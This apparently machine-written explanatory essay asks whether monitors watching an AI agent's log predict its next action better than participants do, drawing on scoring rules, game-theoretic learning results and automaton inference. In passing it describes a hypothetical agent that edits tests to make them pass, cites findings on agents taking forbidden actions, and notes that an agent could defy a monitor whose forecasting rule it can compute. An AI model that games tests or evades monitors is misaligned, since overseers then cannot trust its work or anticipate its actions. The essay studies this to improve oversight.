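# Do Spectators Predict an AI Agent's Next Move Better Than Participants?

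## What the question asks and how a forecast is scored

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task one action at a time. It opens a file, runs a command or sends a message, then uses the result to choose its next action. Developers increasingly have a monitor watch such agents. The monitor may be a person or a second model, and it often sees only the agent's log. A monitor that could forecast the agent's next action would have some warning of trouble, so it matters how well anyone can learn to do this by watching, and whether a participant would do it better. Experimental economists asked much the same question about people playing games for money well before AI agents like these existed.

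Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug. It has read the file that the bug report mentions and run the project's tests, and one test has failed. The monitor must now predict what the agent will do next. It might edit the file, read another one, run the test again or write an explanation. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 logs from three coding agents, with 2,822 steps in total, and found that 23% of the actions were writing a fix, 20% running tests, 20% explaining and 18% exploring files. When a test failed, the agents commonly proposed a new patch. Editing the code is therefore a sensible guess, though the agents differ. One of the three must run tests after every fix, and another does not include testing in its main procedure. The monitor must also decide how much probability to put on its guess.

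### Trajectories and policies

Researchers call the log of such a run a trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel write it as a sequence of triples: a thought in the agent's own words, an action, and the result. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, keep only the actions and what came back. In their notation the trajectory after t steps is τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)), where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ the observation that followed it. The agent then chooses its next action by

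aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ)

Here x is the task and π is the policy, which gives every possible action a probability based on the task and the history. The sign ~ means that the agent draws the action at random with those probabilities. A language model computes a distribution over the next piece of text and samples from it, so the same context can produce different outputs (*Omokage*, 2026). This randomness limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If the agent would edit the file in 70 out of 100 reruns from this exact point, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of an edit, and even a forecaster who knew π perfectly would often be wrong about what the agent does in a single run.

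Next-action prediction means stating a probability for each action the agent might take, before it takes one. The quality of the forecast depends a good deal on how much of the history the forecaster's record preserves. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) sorts coding agents' steps into 13 codes and gives failed and passed test runs different codes. A monitor whose record showed only "ran tests" would not know whether the tests passed, which is the most useful fact in the example.

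### Three different rivals for the spectator

A spectator is a forecaster who sees the trajectory but cannot affect it. A participant can take part in several ways, and "better than a participant" means something different for each.

The participant may be the agent's opponent or partner. When two people play a game repeatedly, each has to guess the other's next move while choosing their own. *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games* (Palfrey and Wang, 2007) compared players' and onlookers' forecasts of the same moves by replaying recorded games from an earlier experiment to students who had not played in them. An onlooker has to infer the opponent's intended next move, which the opponent already knows.

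The participant may also be the agent itself. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) cuts the dialogue off at the current point and adds an instruction to list the next few actions, "starting with the action you take right now". It trains the model to reproduce the actions that followed. An agent asked this way forecasts with the same network that will choose the action, which no outsider can do. It is still unclear whether the agent can use this, because writing a forecast and choosing an action are separate computations, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

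The last rival is an examiner who can test the agent. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 190 points midway through coding runs and let the agent continue eight times from each. If two actions are equally likely at one of these points, the examiner will almost certainly see both, while a spectator sees only one continuation and may never meet the same situation again.

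A spectator could easily predict an agent's next move better than a distracted opponent but worse than an examiner who can restart the agent. A result about one kind of participant is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### What else differs between the two sides

Players and onlookers usually differ in more than whether they take part. They may have different information, since a player knows their own plans, while an onlooker may have the logs of a hundred other runs. They may also have different stakes. A player who earns money from both the game and the forecast has a reason to distort the forecast, for instance by giving a high probability to the move that would lose them the most, so that the forecasting payment offsets some of the loss. Kadane and Winkler called the absence of such interests the "no-stakes" condition, and Palfrey and Wang point out that paying people for their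 play as well as their forecasts violates it. Attention differs too, since the player has to choose a move and forecast in the same minute, while the onlooker only has to forecast.

Then there is practice. Palfrey and Wang's onlookers played ten rounds of the game themselves before they forecast anything, and then forecast 35 moves by seven different pairs. And there is plain ability, which matters most with AI models, where the spectator may be a larger or newer model than the agent. Even the answer sheet can differ. Palfrey and Wang let their onlookers state only probabilities between 10% and 90%, whereas the original players could go all the way to 0 or 100. (They checked whether this mattered by trimming the players' forecasts to the same range, and their results held.)

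In a fair test, both sides forecast the same actions from the same record, with the same pay, practice and ability, and only one side takes part. Comparisons that don't control for such differences can mislead. Earlier studies of coding agents reported that longer trajectories go with failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found that the relationship reverses when task difficulty is held constant.

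Some of these differences come with the role. Players, for example, are busy because they are playing. An experiment that tests whether taking part in itself clouds judgement should give onlookers a second task so that they are busy too. It is also useful to learn simply whom to ask for a forecast, and an experiment with that aim should leave onlookers' attention free, because free attention is an advantage of watching.

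### Hit rate

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of steps at which the agent took the action the forecaster thought most likely. It depends heavily on what counts as an action. *SPORK* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to produce its next tool call at the start of its reasoning. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, the model named the right tool 98.3% of the time and got the exact arguments right 7.6% of the time. The hit rate also depends on when the forecast is made. The model got the exact arguments right 61.0% of the time with 80% of its reasoning written out, and 97.5% of the time at the end of its reasoning. A spectator who can read the agent's reasoning up to the moment it acts has a much easier job than one who sees only past actions.

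Published hit rates are hard to compare for this reason. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) counts a hit only if the tool and every argument match. For He and colleagues, a hit requires the right tool and the right object, such as a particular file, and their better predictor's first guess is correct in 15% of cases. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, report a hit rate of 70.5% for runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, but they sort the steps into about two dozen types, and only the type has to match.

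Hit rate also does not reflect confidence. Forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as hits if the action happens and as misses if it does not.

### Scoring probabilities

Scoring rules grade the probability a forecaster states. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, because exaggerating a probability leaves the expected score unchanged as long as the favourite stays the same.

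The two standard strictly proper rules are about as old as the subject. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. With two possible actions, the quadratic rule in the form that Palfrey and Wang used pays

score = 1 − (probability given to the action not taken)²

Suppose the coding agent will either edit the file or do something else. A forecaster who claims to know nothing gives each outcome 50% and scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 whatever happens. Another forecaster gives an edit 90%, which scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 if the agent edits and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if it doesn't. If the agent edits 55% of the time, the second forecaster averages 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.19 = 0.63, which is below the first forecaster's 0.75 even though the second always favored the more likely action.

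In general, if the true frequency is q and the forecaster always says p, the average score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The first subtracted term, q(1 − q), measures how random the agent is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true frequency, so saying 90% scores better on average than saying 50% only if the agent edits more than 70% of the time.

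The logarithmic rule depends only on p, the probability that the forecaster gave to the action that occurred. The penalty is −log p, called the surprisal. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and a 50/50 forecast has a penalty of exactly one bit. The next table gives the averages for an agent that edits 55% of the time. The last column uses a linear rule, which gives a reward of p.

| Forecast for "edit" | Hit rate | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic cost in bits (lower is better) | Linear score (higher is better) |
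|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (guessing) | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.753 | 0.99 | 0.505 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.630 | 1.58 | 0.540 |

The linear rule ranks the overconfident forecaster first. It is not proper, because forecasters maximize their expected score by claiming certainty about whichever action seems more likely. The quadratic and logarithmic rules agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. If the agent edited 72% of the time, the 90% forecast would beat 50/50 under the quadratic rule (0.766 against 0.75) but lose to it under the logarithmic rule (1.04 bits against 1). Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an experimenter should choose the rule before seeing the results.

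Real agents' next steps are far from evenly spread, at least when sorted into broad types. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues find that a uniform forecast, which gives every type of step equal probability, has a loss of 4.585 bits, corresponding to 24 types. Knowing how common each type is lowers the loss to 2.850 bits. A table of what usually follows the latest step lowers it to 1.071 bits, about the uncertainty of a coin toss. Part of the drop may come from easy predictions, because the researchers count every message in the log as a step, and a tool's reply routinely follows a call.

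Scores are comparable only when forecasters predict the same material. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a difference between scores from different situations may reflect how predictable the situations were rather than the forecasters' skill. A spectator who scores 0.80 on a repetitive agent is not necessarily a better forecaster than a participant who scores 0.76 on an erratic one.

### Calibration

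A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. In the example, the forecaster who says 90% is badly calibrated. One who always says 55% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are nearly useless because they are the same for every case.

Suppose the agent always edits after a wrong result and always reads another file after a missing import, and that 55% of the failures are wrong results. A forecaster who reads the error message can give an edit a probability of 100% or 0% and be right every time. This forecaster and the one who always says 55% are both perfectly calibrated, but the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.753. They differ in discrimination, the ability to give different forecasts in situations that turn out differently. Waghmare and Ziegel break the average penalty down into miscalibration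 minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Under the quadratic rule, the uncertainty is 0.2475 for all three forecasters. The overconfident forecaster's miscalibration adds 0.1225 to the penalty, while the error-message reader's discrimination subtracts the entire 0.2475. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) expresses the same idea in two terms, calibration and refinement, and shows that the split works for every proper rule.

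In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) argue on practical grounds against relying on one summary number. They study forecasts of whether an agent will finish its task, not of its next action, but the argument applies to both. Rescaling a set of probabilities can change the proper score a lot while leaving measures of ranking almost unchanged, and calibration error alone cannot distinguish the forecaster who reads error messages from the one who always says 55%. Forecasts that look confident still need both checks. When He and colleagues grouped their next-action forecasts by the number of serious candidates, the group with five or fewer had the worst calibration error, at 0.076, compared with 0.016 for the group with the most candidates.

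### Rare actions and harmful actions

A forecaster's average score over ordinary steps shows almost nothing about how well it predicts rare ones. If once in a thousand steps the agent deletes a directory it should leave alone, one forecaster might give this the correct probability, 1 in 1,000, and another might give it 1 in 10,000. The tenfold error adds only about 0.002 bits a step to the second forecaster's loss, too little to notice when the typical loss is one bit. Anyone who cares about such events has to score them separately, or watch the surprisal of single steps and treat a jump as an alarm.

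A forecast also doesn't settle whether an action is harmful. Feng and colleagues describe guard models, which receive the same task and trajectory as a forecaster but return a safety judgement. Their example is an agent that uses a secret key for a legitimate purpose and then fails to remove it. An experienced spectator may expect every step. They analysed working solutions that the model GLM-5.3 produced on a coding benchmark and found that 57% of the runs omitted a necessary safety step and 30% contained a forbidden action. If an agent usually fails to remove keys, a well-calibrated forecaster will predict that it will fail again, and will usually be right.

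## Theory: why taking part can make prediction harder

Even if a player and an onlooker had the same information, pay, practice and free attention, one difference would remain: the player's forecast can change the opponent's move. The player uses the forecast to choose a move, and the opponent, who anticipates or observes that move, may then depart from the forecast. An onlooker's forecast has no such effect if kept private. Game theorists have long asked whether rational players who meet repeatedly can learn to predict each other despite this feedback. They can if their beliefs meet a certain condition, but in games of pure conflict it is hard to see how both players would come to meet it.

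### Matching pennies

Ann and Bob each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins a dollar from Ann if they differ. Let p be the probability Ann assigns to Bob playing heads. Playing heads earns her p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and playing tails earns her 1 − 2p, so she plays heads if p is above 50% and tails if it is below. Bob plays the opposite of whichever side he thinks Ann is more likely to play.

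If Ann is certain that Bob will play heads, she plays heads to match him. If Bob predicts her move, he plays tails, and her forecast is wrong. The same problem arises if she is certain he will play tails. Being less certain doesn't help much either, because she plays heads whether she thinks the chance of heads is 51% or 99%.

Ann wins a round exactly when she predicts Bob's coin correctly, and the same goes for Bob. Exactly one of them wins each round, so their hit rates must add up to 100%. Whatever methods they use, the two players average 50%, the same as guessing at random. Both can predict the right probabilities only if each tosses their coin and expects the other to do the same, though neither will know how the other's coin will land. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone.

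An onlooker can do far better when the players are not at the equilibrium. Suppose each player counts the other's past moves and expects the more frequent one, a rule called fictitious play. Let Ann start with a slight lean towards expecting heads (a tally of 1.5 to 1) and Bob with an equal lean towards tails. The first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
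| Ann plays | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| Bob plays | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H |
| Who forecast correctly | Ann | Bob | Bob | Ann | Ann | Ann | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob |

The players made 20 forecasts and got 10 right. An onlooker who knew the counting rule and the starting tallies would get all 20. One who knew neither, but expected each player to repeat their last move, would get 15 of the 18 from the second round on. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) similarly distinguishes the players, who have trouble predicting each other, from an observer, who may still see regularities in their play. Ann could also notice the runs of repeated moves, but once she used them she would play differently, which would change Bob's tallies and therefore the runs.

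Prediction gets harder for a participant when both sides adapt. Taking part isn't enough by itself, because if Ann worked out Bob's counting rule and Bob stuck to it, she could calculate his every move and never lose.

### When players can learn to predict

Blackwell and Dubins proved the basic positive result in 1962, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* goes through the proof. Two forecasters with different prior beliefs, P and Q, watch the same endless stream of data. Suppose P assigns positive probability to every event that Q does, including events about the whole infinite future. Then, with probability one according to Q, the largest gap between the two forecasters' probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If Q is the process that generates the data, the forecaster who starts with P learns to forecast it.

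The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the data so far. Under P, the expected next value of this ratio equals its current value, and a positive quantity with that property converges. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, Q and P must be giving nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, since otherwise new data would keep changing it. Without the condition on P, the ratio can grow for ever when Q is true, and the two forecasters may never agree.

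A stronger condition, called a grain of truth, is easier to picture. The forecaster's belief is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, and the true policy is one of them, with weight w above zero. The probability that the forecaster gives to any record is then at least w times the probability that the true policy gives it. Taking logarithms,

forecaster's total surprisal ≤ true policy's total surprisal + log₂(1/w)

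If a spectator gave the agent's true policy a prior weight of one in a million, their total log loss would be at most about 20 bits higher than that of someone who had known the policy from the start, however long the record. Over 1,000 steps, that averages at most about 0.02 bits a step.

Forecasts of the next event can become accurate long before forecasts of the whole future do. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart, but the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event is still 0.23. The theorem doesn't cover this coin, because both people spread their belief over a continuous range and give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. Their forecasts converge anyway,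 so the theorem's condition is enough for learning but not always necessary.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied the idea to players. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, which is a rule for what to play after every possible history. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players chose, players who update them by Bayes' rule forecast play accurately in the long run. Since both also play best responses, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

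The condition is stricter than it looks because the strategies that must be given some probability are best responses to the players' own beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case that meets the condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player expects the other to cooperate until some date, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's true strategy is always among those the other considered. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they considered, so they would use strategies that neither had thought possible.

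### Why two players rarely meet the condition

No forecasting rule works against every opponent. Nachbar (1996) gives a short proof in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. For any rule that uses the history of play to estimate the probability that the opponent goes left, there is a strategy that goes left whenever that estimate is 50% or less and right otherwise. Against this strategy, the rule is off by at least 50 percentage points in every round. A player can therefore hope to learn to predict only some of the possible strategies, and the opponent's actual strategy has to be one of them.

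Nachbar asks whether a reasonable set of strategies could meet this need. Two players repeat a known game forever, value earlier payoffs more than later ones, and play best responses to their beliefs. Neither has a move that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other does. Each has a set of "conventional" strategies, and the sets are neutral. Roughly, this means they treat both players alike, don't depend on the payoffs, still contain a strategy after a trivial change to it such as swapping heads and tails, and contain an unrandomised version of any randomised strategy in them. One example is the set of strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. Nachbar proves that no belief lets a player both learn to predict all conventional play and have a conventional best response. For many games the proof covers only impatient players, but for matching pennies it covers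 any degree of patience.

In matching pennies, the main step of the proof starts from any unrandomised conventional strategy for Ann. Bob has a strategy that beats it in every round, and because his strategy is only a relabelled version of hers, neutrality makes it conventional too. Against it Ann loses a dollar every round, when she could have broken even by tossing a coin. If she could learn to predict Bob's strategy, she would eventually foresee these losses and stop playing hers, so hers wouldn't have been a best response. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, since a randomised strategy can be a best response only if every unrandomised strategy it mixes is one too.

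Suppose, for instance, that each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails or always tosses the coin. A best response is to look at the opponent's first move and then stick with either heads or tails, but this strategy is not one of the three that the players consider. If both open with heads, Ann keeps playing heads to match Bob, while Bob switches to tails to avoid matching Ann. She then loses every round. Of her three hypotheses, only coin tossing allows one head followed by a long run of tails, so she thinks her choice makes no difference and keeps playing heads. An onlooker with a slightly longer list of hypotheses would soon see what Bob was doing.

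In the published version, Nachbar (1997) describes the general result as each player choosing "a strategy that his opponent was certain would not be played". This means that caution alone can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. For play to converge, the players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every conventional strategy, and under this weaker requirement learning is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games. That makes sense for partners who both want to match, because when one forecasts the other correctly, neither has a reason to switch.

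Foster and Young make no assumptions about the players' beliefs or learning rules. They start with a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. They then shift each payoff once, before play begins, by a small random amount known only to the player who receives that payoff. The players are perfectly rational, discount the future, and learn about each other only from observed moves. If the shifts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not go to zero.

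The proof is simplest for players who care only about the current round. As in the basic game, both can forecast accurately only if they randomise, and a strictly rational player randomises only when two moves have exactly the same expected value. Suppose Ann's prize is worth a to her when both coins show heads, b when both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability she gives to the other player showing heads, she is indifferent only when pa = (1 − p)b, which gives p = b/(a + b). If a is 1 and b is 1.03, her forecast must be exactly 1.03/2.03, or about 0.5074. But her forecast depends only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far, and there are only countably many finite sequences of moves, so she can make only countably many different forecasts. Because a and b are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts equals the required value is zero.

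Players who look ahead might become predictable through threats and rewards, and Foster and Young need a longer argument to rule this out. If both players forecast accurately in a nearly zero-sum game, neither can expect to gain more than a tiny amount. A player who hardly ever used one of their moves would be easy for the other to exploit, so both must randomise for many rounds in a row. Each must then be indifferent between playing one move throughout those rounds and playing the other throughout, which again requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

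The result is narrower than its title suggests. Foster and Young write in their manuscript that someone forecasts badly in almost every period, but in the abstract published in 2001 they claim this only for "a positive fraction of the time", which is closer to what the theorem establishes. The proof also assumes that players are perfectly rational. It fails if they will choose at random between moves of almost equal value, as real people and AI models presumably will.

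### Strategies that can predict each other

Leike and colleagues avoided this obstacle with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether any program, including itself, will output heads with a probability above a given threshold, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle avoids a contradiction even when a program queries it about which output the program is more likely to give and then gives the other, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In that case the oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs heads half the time, and both answers are consistent with the program's behaviour.

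Leike and colleagues used such oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, had not fully solved it. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to their players because the class includes randomised strategies that have no unrandomised counterpart in it. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because payoffs in the 2025 setting cannot be shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can make two moves exactly equal in value.

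No real player could use this directly. A program can approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come at any given time. In matching pennies, very impatient players eventually learn that the opponent plays heads and tails with equal probability. Their forecasts then have a log loss of one bit a round, the same as a uniform forecast, and an onlooker can't do better. An onlooker has an advantage only while play still has patterns that the players fail to exploit.

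More recent work extends the idea to agents that are uncertain about themselves. Wyeth and colleagues construct one that chooses each move by predicting its own later moves instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats agents as part of the environment they are predicting, so they forecast their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can reason about others that run similar algorithms, which allows forms of cooperation that agents modelled as separate from their environment can't achieve. Idealised versions of these agents form consistent predictions of each other. These proofs show that taking part doesn't rule out accurate prediction in principle, but they assume unlimited computing power, so they don't show that a trained language model can do anything similar.

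### How far the spectator escapes

Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Two players trying to predict each other would therefore each need to be more powerful than the other. A spectator only needs to be more powerful than the agents, because they don't need to predict the spectator. If an agent follows some computable rule, a spectator who gives weight to every computable rule has a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's actual rule is among those the spectator considers possible.

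The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the weight. A natural choice is to give a K-bit program a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, which limits the spectator's total excess loss to K bits. Ann's counting rule might take a few hundred bits, but a language model with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes 160 billion, and no log is long enough to make the guarantee useful at that size. A practical spectator needs a better starting point, such as records of similar agents. Even without feedback, a spectator also cannot identify some things by watching.

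Even a forecaster who knows the policy perfectly faces uncertainty from the agent's randomness. For the agent that edits the file in 70 out of 100 reruns, the best forecast of whether it will edit has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits, only 0.12 bits less than a uniform forecast.

Nachbar's contrary opponent is a problem for spectators too. An agent can defy a forecast it hasn't seen if it can compute the spectator's forecasting rule. It might be able to do this if its monitor were a copy of the same model with a familiar prompt. It would also need a reason to avoid being predictable, and an agent that is fixing a bug normally has none. Other kinds of participant don't always face this problem either. An examiner who restarts an agent from a saved point doesn't cause the feedback, because the agent has no memory of the earlier runs. An agent that forecasts itself can benefit from feedback,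 since it can state what it will do and then do it.

### When the agent learns of the forecast

A spectator who publishes a forecast or acts on it starts to influence what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Performative Prediction*. The data depend on the deployed predictor, so a predictor that was best for the old data may be poor for the data it produces. They call a predictor stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. Retraining repeatedly leads to a stable predictor if the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex.

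Suppose a monitor forecasts the probability p that an agent will edit a file and shows the agent the forecast. The agent treats it partly as advice and edits with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. If the monitor forecasts 100%, the agent edits 80% of the time. If the monitor then corrects its forecast to 80%, the agent edits 68% of the time, and further corrections bring both numbers to 50%. They converge because any change in the forecast changes the agent's probability of editing by only 0.6 times as much. Bob, by contrast, would play tails whenever the monitor forecast that heads was more likely, and heads whenever it forecast that tails was. Because the monitor became a player by disclosing its forecast, it would switch between heads and tails forever if it corrected itself after each round.

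Disclosing a forecast to the agent can also make a scoring rule reward false forecasts, even if the rule is strictly proper for a silent spectator. In the file-editing example, the stable forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. If the monitor forecasts 100% instead, the agent edits 80% of the time and the error falls to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it pushes the agent towards more predictable behaviour.

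Intervening has a similar effect. If a monitor blocks an action because it looks dangerous, nobody can tell whether the agent would have completed it, and the block influences everything the agent does afterwards. The cleanest test of a spectator's next-action predictions is therefore one in which nobody uses them until the run is over.

### Calibration without knowledge

A spectator can become calibrated without learning anything about the agent. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), even for outcomes chosen by an adversary who knows the forecasting method and the full history. The forecaster must randomise, because an adversary can defeat any fixed rule by doing the opposite of what it predicts. The adversary must also choose each outcome without seeing the forecaster's latest random draw.

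Foster later published a simpler method. The forecaster chooses only from a grid of probabilities, such as the multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%, and keeps a record for each. At 0% the event can't have happened less often than stated, and at 100% it can't have happened more often. So if no value has a good record, there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds chosen so that the expected changes in their records nearly cancel, whatever the adversary does. In the long run, the stated probabilities match the frequencies to within about the gap between neighbouring values.

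Well-calibrated forecasts can still miss a predictable pattern, as fictitious play shows. In this model, each player tallies the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to that tally. When Ann and Bob play matching pennies this way, their tallies and the actual frequencies of heads and tails drift towards 50%. After enough rounds, Ann's forecasts are all close to 50% and Bob plays heads about half the time, so she is well calibrated by any ordinary check. Yet Bob's next move is fully determined by his tally of Ann's past moves, which are in the record.

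## Theory: what cannot be learned by watching alone

A spectator's forecasts can fail even when the agent follows a simple fixed rule and ignores everyone's predictions. The spectator sees the agent act only in the situations that come up, and two agents that behave alike in all of them may behave differently in the next one.

Suppose two coding agents run the tests after every edit. Agent A always edits the project's code. Agent B does too, except when two test runs in a row have failed, and then it edits the tests so that they pass. On a project where the tests never fail twice in a row, the two agents produce identical trajectories.

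Suppose a spectator starts out 90% sure that the agent is A and 10% sure that it is B. Both hypotheses give every observed action the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the spectator at 90% and 10% however many steps go by. When the tests fail twice in a row, the spectator gives tampering a 10% chance. If the agent is B, that forecast incurs a loss of 3.3 bits, and from then on the spectator knows the agent is B. This is the largest loss the grain-of-truth bound allows for a 10% prior, but the bound doesn't specify when the loss will occur. The spectator forecasts the usual next action perfectly and incurs the entire loss at the one step a monitor cares about.

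### Machines that fit the same record

Computer scientists have studied this problem with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. A fixed rule determines the machine's next state from its current state and the input. In the version that Edward Moore studied in 1956, the output depends only on the current state. If the inputs are test results, agent A has one state, and agent B needs three, for zero, one, and two or more consecutive failures. Real agents are far more complicated and partly random, which makes the spectator's task harder.

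Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of tests, some other machine would give the same outputs on those tests but different outputs on a further one. However, if two machines are known to have at most n states each, and they behave differently at all, some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs reveals the difference. An examiner who can restart the machine could therefore try every sequence of that length, while a spectator has to wait for the right one to occur. The number of sequences to try at least doubles with each extra input.

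### Assuming the simplest machine

A spectator might sensibly assume that the agent is the simplest machine that fits the record. On the project without repeated failures, that machine is A, so the spectator is wrong if the agent is B. The simplest machine can also be hard to find. Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of data is NP-hard, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

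Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, prove that the problem stays NP-complete when the data are the full record of a single run, even with only two possible inputs and two possible outputs. They have in mind someone who has a trace of one execution and can't reset the machine or explore it systematically, which is close to a spectator's position.

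The proof builds on an earlier one by Zhang, which turns a colouring puzzle into a record of a machine's inputs and outputs. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network with K colours so that linked points have different colours. Each point becomes an input. For each link, the record includes a follow-up input that produced different outputs depending on which of the two points came before it. The two points must therefore have left the machine in different states, just as they must have different colours. A machine with K + 1 states can fit the record exactly when K colours are enough, so a fast way to find small machines would also be a fast way to solve colouring puzzles, which are known to be hard. Dumitru and colleagues join the pieces into one run with long blocks of zeros, which force any small machine back to the same state each time.

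Accepting a fairly small machine instead of the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier. With records of several runs, it is still NP-hard to guarantee finding a machine whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest machine's size. Whether this is also true for a single run is an open question.

These hardness results describe worst cases, and some records are easier to learn from. If a record covers every input sequence up to a sufficient length, an algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973 finds the smallest machine quickly. An examiner can choose inputs that produce such a record, but a spectator has no way to ensure one. A forecaster also doesn't always need the smallest machine. Cho and colleagues' table of what usually follows a coding agent's latest step cut the loss sharply without trying to reconstruct the agent's full rule. The hardness results matter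 less for predicting the usual next action than for working out what the agent would do in a situation that the record doesn't contain.

### Learning by asking

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave an efficient method for learning a finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner restarts the machine, feeds it a chosen sequence of inputs and sees the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives an input sequence on which it is wrong.

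The method keeps a list of histories that lead to different states and a list of follow-ups that tell those histories apart. An Oxford lecture note, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, describes a compact version. When applying it to agent B, the examiner can restart the agent and choose which test results it receives.

At first both lists contain only the empty sequence. The examiner checks what the agent edits at the start, after one pass and after one failure, and finds that it edits the code each time. All three histories look alike, so the first hypothesis is a one-state machine, which is agent A. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample "fail, fail".

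The examiner now looks for the point in the counterexample where the hypothesis breaks down. The hypothesis treats one failure as equivalent to no history at all. But if one more failure follows, the agent edits the tests in the first case and the code in the second. The examiner therefore adds "fail" to the histories and "one more failure" to the follow-ups. Checking each history extended by one input turns up another new state, because after "fail, fail" the agent is already editing the tests. The finished table looks like this:

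| Test results so far | Agent edits now | Agent edits after one more failure | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Code | Code | 1 |
| Fail | Code | Tests | 2 |
| Fail, fail | Tests | Tests | 3 |
| Pass | Code | Code | 1 |
| Fail, pass | Code | Code | 1 |
| Fail, fail, pass | Code | Code | 1 |
| Fail, fail, fail | Tests | Tests | 3 |

The top three rows are the states, and the other four show where a further pass or failure leads. A failure moves the agent from state 1 to state 2, and another moves it from state 2 to state 3. The rows and these two transitions describe agent B completely. The table uses 11 different input sequences. The examiner needed two equivalence queries, as the teacher confirmed the second hypothesis.

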